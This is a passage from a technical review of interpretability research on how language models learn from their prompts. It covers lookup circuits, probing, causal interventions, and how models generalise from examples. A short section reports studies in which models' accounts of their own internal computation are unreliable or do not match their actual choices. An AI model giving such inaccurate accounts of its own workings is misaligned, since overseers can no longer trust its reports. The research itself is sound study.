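Gao and Gao tested whether the named parts are sufficient by replacing the output of every other head at the arrow with its output on a comparable prompt. With 79 heads left intact, the model kept about 60% of its margin. A larger set of 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads was enough to get the answer but didn't reproduce the full model's confidence. The margin was higher than in the full model, rising from 0.55 to about 1.44 nats for labels like "foo" and "bar", because many of the replaced heads normally lower it.

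This test left the label tokens untouched, so it covers how the model reads the slots but not how it builds them, which is when a gradient-like update could occur. When the model processes the tenth label, for example, it could in principle compare it with a prediction based on the first nine and store more if the label is surprising. Gao and Gao found no step that resembles a gradient update, but none of their interventions targets such a prediction error, so their evidence for lookup is stronger than their evidence that nothing else happens. Still, their results don't require error correction. Every example in these prompts fits the same simple rule, so little error would be left to correct after the first few.

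They also built the circuit twice, first by setting the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand. This transformer reproduced the lookup, and closing or opening its gate had the expected effects, so the parts can work together.

For the second, they trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million weights on an artificial version of the task. The network developed slots and readers but no gate. Retrieving a label was always correct in the training data, so suppressing retrieval would not have improved its performance. They then changed the data so that the query's label was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned this task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and about 2 without. Pushing the gate signal in either direction had the intended effect in some runs but not in others, so the signal is only part of what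 controls the lookup.

### Failed predictions and other models

Gao and Gao also tried to predict how much attention each reader pays to matching slots. If every matching slot has score L and every other slot has score 0, the share is

m = n eᴸ / (n eᴸ + (N − n) + c)

Here n is the number of matching slots, N is the total number of slots, and c covers the sink and everything else in the prompt. If L = 2 and c = 20, m is 0.63 with six matching slots out of twelve and 0.26 with one out of two. Constants fitted on prompts with twelve examples predicted attention in prompts with one slot per class fairly well, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

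The formula failed on prompts with eighteen examples. In the illustration, nine matching slots out of eighteen should raise m to 0.70. In the real models, the total hardly rose, because the additional slots shared a nearly fixed amount of attention. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen, about twice the limit Gao and Gao had set. They can't yet explain why each head's total stays nearly fixed.

Two other predictions also failed. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, but the brakes stayed about the same and the readers became more important. They also expected removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions to lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16 nats, and the confidence interval included zero.

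The basic separation of keys and values held in all three models, but other parts of the mechanism varied. Llama's gate is much weaker, and when no label repeats, Llama still answers with a label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the heads that detect repeats changed the gate signal as expected in every model but changed the answers as expected only in Qwen.

When the labels are meaningful, word meanings learned in pretraining also affect the model's answer. If "food" labels sentences about animals and "animal" labels sentences about food, the examples and the words' meanings favour opposite answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion weights, the two influences cancelled almost exactly, giving a margin of −0.03. At 8 billion weights the examples had the stronger influence, with a margin of 1.05. Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a gate at every size,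 but the influence of word meaning comes mostly from outside this circuit. In Brown and colleagues' terms, the model both learns the new pairing and recognises a familiar one, and the balance between the two depends on the model's size.

All of these results are for short sentences, and almost all are for two classes and at most twelve examples. Gao and Gao make no claim about following instructions, longer tasks or learning many classes at once.

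### Predicting sequences with a hidden state

Yijia Dai and colleagues chose a task in which a learner has to estimate probabilities from noisy data generated by a hidden Markov model. Such a model might have four hidden states, for example. At each step it prints one symbol, with probabilities set by its current state, and then moves to its next state at random. An observer sees only the symbols, so to predict well it has to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. This makes the task harder than the Markov chains in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, where every state is visible.

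The researchers tested 12 open-weight language models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Their 75 settings varied in how randomly the hidden state changed, how noisy the symbols were, and the number of symbols (two, four or eight). The models received only a stream of symbols, without instructions or fine-tuning. As the stream grew, most models' predictions approached those of an oracle given the true probabilities of the machine generating the symbols. The Qwen models did so most reliably, while the OLMo models got worse on long sequences.

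The researchers then compared the models with four types of algorithm that have to learn from the symbols.

| Method | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly improves an estimate of the machine's probabilities, then tracks its hidden state |
| Spectral | Derives a rule for updating the belief from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples |
| Linear n-gram | Adds up a separate contribution from each of the last n symbols |
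| Non-linear n-gram | Makes a separate prediction for every combination of the last n symbols |

The two n-gram methods differ in how much they have to learn. With four symbols and n = 4, the linear version has 16 inputs, one for each symbol at each of the four positions. The non-linear version in its simplest form has 256 inputs, one for each possible sequence of four symbols.

No method matched the language models in every setting. Yijia Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it predicted well even from very short sequences, while the language models improved gradually. They kept the other three as candidates and showed that a transformer could implement each. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model, and it learned something very close to an n-gram predictor. But that transformer could store the Markov model's probabilities in its weights, so it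 didn't have to learn them in context.

### A probe and three patches

Yijia Dai and colleagues looked for the candidate algorithms inside a pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B. They recorded its residual stream at every layer as vectors of 2,048 numbers, then used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these vectors vary most, often keeping only eight. They then used ridge regression to predict a candidate algorithm's internal quantity, such as its belief about the hidden state, from the vectors' coordinates along those directions. Restricting the probe to a few directions makes it less likely to pick up information that the model barely represents, though the vectors can vary a lot along a direction that the model doesn't use.

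The next step was to check whether the model uses what the probe finds. The researchers chose pairs of sequences on which a candidate algorithm's states disagreed about the most probable value. They ran the model on one sequence, inserted information from the other, and checked whether its top prediction changed to match. They did this in three ways:

- A full patch replaces the entire residual vector at one layer and position.
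- A subspace patch replaces only the main directions found by the principal component analysis.
- A probe-inverse patch makes the smallest change that gives the probe the desired reading.

As an example of the last, suppose the probe estimates a quantity by doubling the activation's first coordinate. If the coordinates are (1, 5), the estimate is 2. To make it 3, the patch changes the coordinates to (1.5, 5) and nothing else. If the model's prediction changes as it should for a quantity of 3, the first coordinate affects the output.

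When a machine's hidden state changed quickly and its symbols were reliable, the latest symbol was nearly enough to predict the next one. Patching a bigram, a prediction from the latest symbol alone, then steered the model almost as well as patching the oracle's belief. When the state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the probe could still read the bigram easily, but patching it had almost no effect, so the model was relying on something else.

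In both cases, a soft n-gram had the strongest causal effect among the learned candidates. The researchers use this term for both linear and non-linear versions, and in this comparison they patched a linear n-gram over the last four symbols. In the slow, noisy case, the language model's predictions also became very similar to the linear n-gram's after 64 symbols, while the bigram and spectral methods still lagged after 4,096.

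In OLMo-2-1B, the probe could accurately decode the oracle's belief from the activations, but even a full patch failed to move the predictions towards it. At the last layer, a full patch makes the model output what it would have predicted for the other sequence, so a failure there means that OLMo's predictions don't follow the belief even without any intervention.

### What makes an n-gram "gradient-descent-like"?

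Yijia Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use limited-window approximations that resemble gradient descent. Their experiments support the claim about a limited window much better than the claim about gradient descent.

A linear n-gram model predicts Wψ, where ψ encodes the last n symbols and W holds the weights. Gradient descent would describe how W changes as more symbols arrive, but the patches change the prediction Wψ, not W. The researchers probed for W and recovered it better with more directions, but they don't report patching it. They calculated the W behind the patched predictions with ridge regression, which takes no gradient steps.

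The comparison of behaviour did include n-gram models trained by gradient descent. A version that applies the delta rule after every symbol did not perform as well as the language models or the oracle. A version trained with cross-entropy loss matched their performance, and so did ridge regression. So the behaviour doesn't rule out gradient descent, but it gives no reason to prefer it to a direct solution such as ridge regression.

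In its simplest non-linear form, an n-gram doesn't need a fitting procedure at all, because ridge regression reduces to smoothed counting, much as regression did for the Markov chains. The researchers' own construction for gradient descent makes this clear. Attention first finds earlier places with the same recent symbols and counts what came next. Later layers then take gradient steps using only those counts:

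w ← w − (η/m) (N softmax(w) − c)

N is the number of matches, c lists how often each symbol followed them, w holds the scores for the next symbol, and m is the number of training examples. Suppose A followed three times and B once. Starting from equal scores and with η/m = 0.5, the probability of A is 0.73 after one gradient step and 0.746 after two, approaching 0.75. Dividing the counts by their total gives 0.75 in one step, so gradient steps add little once a transformer has found the matches.

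Exact matching can't explain all of the results, though. After 64 symbols, the context contains at most about 60 of the 256 possible four-symbol sequences, so the latest four symbols will usually have no exact earlier match. Since the model already behaves much like a linear four-symbol predictor by then, it must also learn from histories that match only partly.

Fitting additive weights is one way to do this, and attention is another. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, a two-layer circuit gives each earlier position a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching symbols. For example, suppose C followed the only exact match of the last two symbols, and D followed each of three places where only one of the two matched. If each matching symbol multiplies the weight by e, C gets a weight of 7.4 and D a total of 8.2, so the probability of C is 0.48. If each match multiplies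 the weight by e³, it rises to 0.87. The circuit can therefore shift smoothly between relying on rare exact matches and pooling many partial ones, without fitting any weights to the prompt.

In the same work, a special token at the start of the sequence takes some of the attention and adds a small constant count to every possible symbol. The attention sink in Gao and Gao's circuit enters the softmax in the same way, but it mainly prevents the model from copying a label. Yijia Dai and colleagues did not include this soft-matching circuit among their candidates, so it remains a plausible explanation of their results.

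The two teams' findings are therefore compatible. In Gao and Gao's task, the model already represents the classes and only has to match each one to its label, so a lookup is enough. In the hidden Markov task, it has to estimate probabilities by combining many noisy observations. It might do that by updating weights, solving a regression directly, or reading from partly matching places in the sequence. To test for gradient updates, researchers would have to change W partway through a sequence and see whether the model's later updates correct the resulting error. If the model instead reads its estimate afresh from earlier positions, it should return to its original predictions at the next symbol.

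## What output curves, probes and interventions can establish

Comparing outputs can show that a network gives the same answers as an algorithm. A probe can show that the network contains the algorithm's intermediate states. Only an intervention can show that the network uses those states to produce its answers.

### Prompts on which the candidates disagree

Suppose a network has trained on noiseless lines through the origin and might estimate the slope in one of three ways. Least squares divides the sum of xy by the sum of x². The second method averages the ratios y/x, and the third uses the ratio from the latest example alone. All three give the same answer on every noiseless prompt, so such prompts cannot distinguish them. But if the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 3, y = 3, the estimated slopes are 1.1, 1.5 and 1.0, and the predictions at x = 2 are 2.2, 3.0 and 2.0.

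No training prompt looked like this one, so the network may handle it unusually. Garg and colleagues' transformer, for example, stopped matching least squares when they tripled the scale of the inputs. Slightly changing one label in an otherwise ordinary prompt keeps the test closer to the training prompts. With inputs of 1 and 3, raising the first label by 0.1 should raise the answer at x = 2 by 0.02 under least squares and by 0.1 under the average of ratios. The change should have no effect if the network uses only the latest example.

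The same approach works for more complicated candidates. Researchers can write each candidate as a program, fit its free settings (such as a learning rate or a ridge penalty) on one set of prompts, and then search for other prompts where the candidates' predictions differ by much more than the network's usual error. If they fitted the settings on the test prompts, a flexible candidate could match almost anything.

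A learning curve is weaker evidence than answers to individual prompts, because two methods can make different mistakes at the same average rate. The VSML plots show individual predictions, but they rule out only the versions of SGD that Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried. Outputs can't distinguish methods that give the same output for every possible prompt, such as converged gradient descent and a direct least-squares calculation.

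One way around this is to make the network output its intermediate states. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) trains transformers to output an estimate of the weight vector instead of a label. But this training explicitly targets gradient descent, so the result, like the cloned VSML learner, shows only what the architecture can do.

### What a successful probe means

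A probe is a small trained model, so it may learn to compute a quantity that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them.

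A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe also got most of the random tags right, its accuracy on the real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

A high score on a control task doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task unaided. To memorise a random tag for each word, the probe has to identify the word, and the network's activations help it do so. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

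A good control therefore tests for the particular shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will work when patched. States early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among the states at each position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

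For in-context regression, one suitable control would be a scrambled moment vector, in which each label multiplies the *next* example's input. Computing it takes the same kind of arithmetic as computing the real moment vector, but no regression method needs it. If a probe recovered both equally well, the probe itself would probably be doing the multiplication. Akyürek and colleagues addressed a related worry with a control network that had nothing to learn in context.

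Even a probe that passes every control can identify only a quantity, not how the network computed it. Take the examples x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, and suppose a probe recovers a slope of 1.67. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 10/(5 + 1) = 1.67, and so does one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of ⅓. Bayesian averaging also gives 1.67 if the network remembers two training slopes, 1 and 2, and expects labels so noisy that these examples favour the slope of 2 by only two to one.

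Following the decoded slope over several prompts separates these methods:

| Examples in the prompt | Ridge regression | One gradient step | Average of two remembered slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Both examples repeated | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| Labels changed to 3 and 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.89 |

Repetition doesn't affect the gradient step, because the step uses the average error. An average of the remembered slopes can't be above 2. But we can't use a decoded weight vector to tell ridge regression from Bayesian averaging over all slopes with a matching Gaussian prior, because the two always give the same result.

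### Decodable quantities that the network does not use

An activation that preserves the information in a prompt also preserves everything one could calculate from the prompt. Each layer forms many nonlinear combinations of its inputs, and some mixture of them may approximate a probe's target by accident.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested for this with an arithmetic task. The network receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to output the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

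digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. Three ten-layer transformers trained on this task got 99.83% of new problems right on average.

Linear probes recovered every step of the formula. At the token for D, they recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A linear fit to the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50. But probes also recovered much of this information from the networks before training, when their weights were random, in some cases nearly as well as after training. The probe results therefore don't establish that the network worked through the formula in stages.

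Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the token for D by replacing its keys and values with those from another problem. If the output positions read the quotient there, a different N should change the answer (with N = 100, the quotient is 6.25 and the digit is 6). But when the other problem differed only in N or only in B, the network always kept its original answer. When it differed only in D, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. So the output positions read only D from this token, and N and B reach them by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat don't rule out that the network calculates the quotient once all three have arrived.

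The opposite mistake is also possible. A network may use a quantity while the probe points in a direction that has no effect, so a failed intervention can wrongly suggest that the quantity is unused. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens with ordinary least-squares probes. Along each main direction of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

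w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, σ² is the variance along the direction, n is the number of examples, and λ is the ridge penalty. Least squares sets λ to zero. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the target. Another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0005, about what chance would produce with 400 examples and a target variance of 1. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 5, so the meaningless direction gets the larger weight. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.0495.

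Emneby and colleagues compared directions found by least-squares probes, by ridge probes, and by training only for the right effect under intervention. One test used a small transformer that predicts the output of a three-state hidden Markov model, and the target was the correct belief about the hidden state. The other used Llama-2-7B, and the target was a named person's birth year. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

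| Method | Belief: decoding | Belief: intervention | Birth year: decoding | Birth year: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The least-squares probes decoded most accurately but were the least effective for steering. For birth years, steering with them gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Testing the probes on new data revealed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in the small transformer. There, least squares still decoded held-out sequences about ten times better than ridge, even though steering with it had almost no effect on the output.

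The ridge results depend on the size of the penalty. Emneby and colleagues chose the one that gave the best interventions, and stronger penalties made the interventions worse again. Choosing the penalty by decoding accuracy, as is common, might not find a direction that is useful for interventions. Yijia Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by also restricting their ridge probes to the directions of highest variance.

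*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) shows that the result of an intervention can also depend on where researchers make it. In a sequence such as ([{}]), every closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. Two-layer transformers learned this almost perfectly, and probes could partly recover nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the two directions that best encoded distance had no effect on accuracy, while removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 percentage points. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4.

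Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the attention link, not the decoded directions. But in an appendix, they report that when they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys that determine attention, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The networks seem to use the information in these directions to find the bracket and to depend on it little afterwards. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because they removed 8 to 32 dimensions and report no comparison with random directions for this test.

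In larger models, a probe may mix features that affect the model's output with features that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B into the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which describes an activation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features from both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random ones.

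A model can also use something it learned from its prompt for one purpose but not for another. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned a random word to each cell of a grid and showed models a long random walk over it. The activations for the words gradually took on the layout of the grid, and the models could continue the walk. The researchers then added examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two cells below it. On a 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was only about 40%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't too hard for them. OLMo similarly formed a belief about the hidden Markov state but didn't use it.

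### What interventions add, and what they leave open

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, provide good evidence that a model stores an estimate of the task and uses it. They trained small transformers on a few regression problems, loaded dice or Markov chains. Each training task had its own direction in the activations. As a prompt grew longer, the activations moved towards the right task's direction, and the mixture of directions closely followed the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks.

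The researchers then replaced this mixture with a random one. In regression, the typical gap between the network's predictions and those the new mixture implied fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The network therefore uses the mixture as a record of which task it is probably facing. But the experiment changes the record only after the network has formed it, so it doesn't show how each example updates the record.

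Networks that had trained on more varied tasks used a second, almost separate set of directions for unfamiliar tasks. In regression, removing the first set erased 84% of the benefit of context on the main training tasks and none of it on new tasks. Removing the second set erased 3% of the benefit on the main training tasks and 85% on new tasks. This is strong evidence for two stores, one for recognising tasks and one for learning them. Yan and colleagues found that the second set encodes statistics of the context, but they don't explain how the network turns these into predictions.

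Removing a component can make it look less important than it is, because other components often seem to compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that much of this compensation is already present before the removal. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed reliably, and roughly linearly, with the strength of the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it.

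Suppose a later component contributes 1 − 3λ to the answer, where λ is the strength of the earlier signal. The component contributes −2 when the signal is at full strength (λ = 1) and +1 when the signal disappears (λ = 0). The same rule produces both values, even though the change looks like a separate mechanism for repairing the damage.

This matters for tests of gradient-like learning, because a network that corrects errors would also counteract changes that researchers make to its estimate. An error-correcting layer moves the estimate towards whatever value fits the examples, so changing the labels should change where the estimate settles, whereas a fixed counterweight responds to the altered signal in the same way whatever the labels are.

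Interventions can also create activations that never occur naturally, and the network may then respond through pathways it doesn't normally use. Copying values from real prompts, as Emneby and colleagues did with Llama, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a value that is normal in one prompt may be very unusual alongside another prompt's activations.

More than one algorithm may also pass the same causal test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network so small that they could check a very large number of explanations. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

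In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts that each computed XOR perfectly alone. On average, each part had 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, although training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number.

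Language models are too large for such a search, so nobody knows how serious the problem is for them. But an explanation that passes an intervention test may not be the only one that would. An intervention is most useful when the leading explanations predict different results.

### What models say about their own learning

It would be much easier to ask a model how it learned from its prompt, but no published study appears to have checked such an account against the model's internals. The closest work concerns preferences learned through fine-tuning. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine to buy, according to hidden weights on features like price and noise. At an early checkpoint, its choices followed the intended weights with a correlation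 of 0.82, but the weights it stated correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to report its preferences. Across 32 pairs of models, those that reported accurately used more similar components for choosing and reporting.

There is also evidence that models' self-reports can be unreliable. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), researchers gave models a tool that supposedly cleared "internal buffers" but had no effect on the task. The models' reports about their internal state changed anyway. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that plausible explanations may have no relation to the computation behind a decision. A model's report that it had fitted a line to the examples would not be good evidence that it had.

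### A test that would separate the two accounts

A gradient-like learner needs a stored estimate that changes with the prediction error and determines its later answers. A convincing test would show all of this in the same network.

Researchers would first have to find the estimate, using a ridge probe and prompts for which rival methods imply different values. They would then keep one example the same and vary what comes before it, so that it is sometimes expected and sometimes surprising. Suppose the example is x = 1, y = 2 and the learning rate is ½. If the current estimate is 0, 1 or 2, a delta rule should raise it by 1, 0.5 or 0 respectively, while a Hebbian memory would add the same amount whatever the estimate.

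They would then alter the estimate directly, leave the earlier examples unchanged, and show the network one more example. The table gives the share of the alteration that should remain in the network's answer for the original input, if all inputs have length 1.

| Learner | After another example with the same input | After an example with an orthogonal input |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, learning rate ½ | ½ | 1 |
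| Hebbian memory | 1 | 1 |
| Hebbian memory that fades by half at each step | ½ | ½ |
| Lookup that rereads the earlier examples | 0 | 0 |

The second kind of example is necessary because a fading memory also loses half of the alteration in the first case. Only the delta rule removes part of the alteration when the new example bears on it and leaves it alone otherwise. A learner that keeps a running average for each input would behave similarly, but the test doesn't need to rule it out, since updating an average means adding a fraction of the error. If a transformer instead takes its gradient steps from layer to layer, researchers would have to alter the estimate between layers and check whether the remaining layers correct it.

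The intervention should keep values within their natural range, and an equally large change in a random direction should have little effect. Changing the new example's label should also shift the later answers by the predicted amount, which would rule out a fixed compensating effect.

Zhou and colleagues have come closest to this with their edits in Llama 2, although their unedited vectors didn't produce error-driven behaviour. Editing the verb's bias had an effect from layer 5, the earliest they tested, while editing the error signal had an effect only from layer 15. The model may therefore combine its expectation with the observed structure somewhere between those layers.

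The test would be easier to interpret in a recurrent learner such as VSML, which can't reread its earlier examples. Researchers could alter its state to raise one image's score for some class, then show it another labelled image. If the increase shrank after a similar image but not after one that shared no bright pixels with the first, VSML would be correcting errors. If it shrank in neither case, VSML would be adding associations.

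## What the mechanism predicts about behaviour

Knowing how a model learns from its prompt is most useful for predicting its behaviour on kinds of prompt that nobody has tried, since past results already show what it is likely to do on familiar ones. Predictions for untried prompts depend on whether the model fits its examples in many gradient steps, updates an estimate by the delta rule, looks up similar examples by softmax attention, or identifies a known task by Bayesian inference.

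In the table, "derived" means that the prediction follows from the learner's equations, and "observed" means that researchers have seen the predicted behaviour in a network that behaves like that learner. "Untested" means that the equations don't determine the result, so only an experiment on the particular network could show it.

| Change | Iterated gradient fitting | Delta-rule updating | Softmax lookup | Bayesian task identification |
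|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples reordered | Same answer (derived) | Recent examples count more (derived) | Same answer if attention ignores position (derived); reordering shifts Qwen's answers (observed) | Same answer (derived) |
| One contradictory example | Modest shift (derived) | Large shift if it comes last, small if it comes early (derived) | Shift in proportion to the attention it gets (derived) | Almost no shift if the known tasks allow for errors (derived) |
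| Query outside the range of the examples | Trend continues (observed in regression transformers) | Trend continues (derived) | Answer stays within the range of the labels (derived) | Answer follows the recognised task (derived) |
| Many more examples | Improvement until the number of steps is the limit (derived) | Improvement stops early if labels are noisy (derived) | Improvement as examples close to the query accumulate (derived) | Sudden rise, then no change (derived) |
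| A rule the model does not already represent | Success only if existing features can express the rule (derived) | As for gradient fitting, but one pass may be too little (untested) | No generalisation to new inputs (observed) | A known rule in place of the new one (observed in Markov-chain networks) |

Eight examples with the same input, x = 1, show how far apart the forecasts can be. Seven have the label 2 and one has the label −2. Gradient fitting to convergence and a softmax lookup that attends to all eight equally both give the average, 1.5. A delta rule with a step size of ½ gives 1.98 if the contradictory example comes first and about 0 if it comes last. A Bayesian learner that knows only the slopes 2 and −2, and expects one label in ten to have the wrong sign, favours the slope of 2 by more than 500,000 to 1.

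The step size also limits how much the delta rule can gain from more data. With a step size of ½ and noisy labels, its estimate never becomes more reliable than a plain average of three examples, because each update takes as much weight from old examples as it gives to the new one.

Testing a model on a rule it doesn't represent is a poor way to tell whether it learns by fitting or by lookup. In Gao and Gao's experiments, classes absent from the model's representations never became usable lookup keys, but a linear fit to the same representations would also have failed.

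### Generalising by rule or by resemblance

Suppose a prompt labels red squares and red circles +1 and blue circles −1. A learner that has learned to label by colour will label a blue square −1. A learner that compares whole examples will favour neither label, because a blue square shares its shape with a red square and its colour with a blue circle.

The mechanisms give different scores for this query, the blue square. If each colour and shape has its own weight, Hebbian storage is equivalent to one gradient step from zero, which gives weights of 2 for red, −1 for blue, 1 for square and 0 for circle. It generalises by resemblance, and the blue square scores exactly 0 because it shares one feature with an example of each label. Gradient descent to convergence gives −1 because it generalises by rule. Red squares and red circles have the same label, so any linear fit that gets both right must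 give the two shapes equal weight, and only colour can then change the score. One pass of the delta rule, with steps that fully correct each error, gives a score between 0 and −0.5, depending on the order of the examples.

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran this test on small transformers, using pairs of random vectors in place of colours and shapes. When the networks learned the labels through training, they followed the rule every time. Networks that first trained on other few-shot tasks and then saw the labelled examples only in context chose the two candidate labels equally often. In most runs the researchers showed the equivalent of the blue circle twice as often, to balance the labels, but the pattern was the same without the repetition. A plain sum of similarities would have leaned towards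 −1 when the blue circle appeared twice, so it doesn't describe these networks exactly.

The bias depended on training. After training on sequences that required the rule, the same kind of transformer followed it in context. A language model with 70 billion weights, tested with colour and shape words, also followed the rule to some extent, while one with a billion weights compared whole examples. Chan and colleagues suggest that following rules helps a model predict ordinary text, and that only large models learn to do it. So a forecaster can't tell from the architecture alone how a transformer will generalise. Following the rule also doesn't prove gradient fitting, because a Bayesian learner that expects simple rules would do the same.

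The gap between learning from a prompt and learning through weights is larger for reversed facts. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), GPT-3 models given a fact about an invented person in the prompt restated it in the opposite direction 97–100% of the time. After fine-tuning on such facts in only one direction, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 0% in the other direction.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more systematic by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. On reversed descriptions of fictional celebrities, the model was almost always right with the documents in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%, but the fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred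 names it had learned to produce during fine-tuning.

The advantage of the prompt was smaller or absent elsewhere:

- When the facts were about invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the prompt still did better on reversals, but by less. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered accuracy from the prompt.
- On syllogisms, which combine two statements into a conclusion, the prompt did much better.
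- In a larger web of facts about 110 renamed categories, fine-tuning did support some reversals, perhaps because related facts offered another route to the answer. For categories that the documents mentioned only once, the prompt hardly helped.
- A smaller Gemini model with eight billion weights did worse from the prompt than from fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises many earlier comparisons for using different models or unequal numbers of examples. Lampinen and colleagues mostly avoid these problems, but for their largest datasets they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt.

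An associative matrix helps explain the reversals. If W stores a description under the key of a name, multiplying W by the name returns the description, but multiplying W by the description returns nothing useful. The delta rule has the same limitation. Attention can retrieve either one from the other because the whole sentence is still in the context. The reversal results are therefore further evidence that a prompt doesn't act like fine-tuning of the whole model, but they don't rule out a small internal model that the network fits in both directions.

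Lampinen and colleagues also used the difference to improve fine-tuning. They had the model draw inferences from the documents in its prompt, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy, in many cases above that of in-context learning.

### When one example contradicts the rest

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on rules that they could learn only from the prompt. In one task, the prompt contains sums such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", and the model must infer whether the question mark means plus, minus or times. In the other, it must learn which colour an invented word stands for. The researchers then changed a single example to fit a different rule, such as "7 ? 2 = 5".

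Corrupting one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when the prompt also contained seven correct examples. In the arithmetic task, when the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. A random choice between the two wrong operators would follow it 50% of the time.

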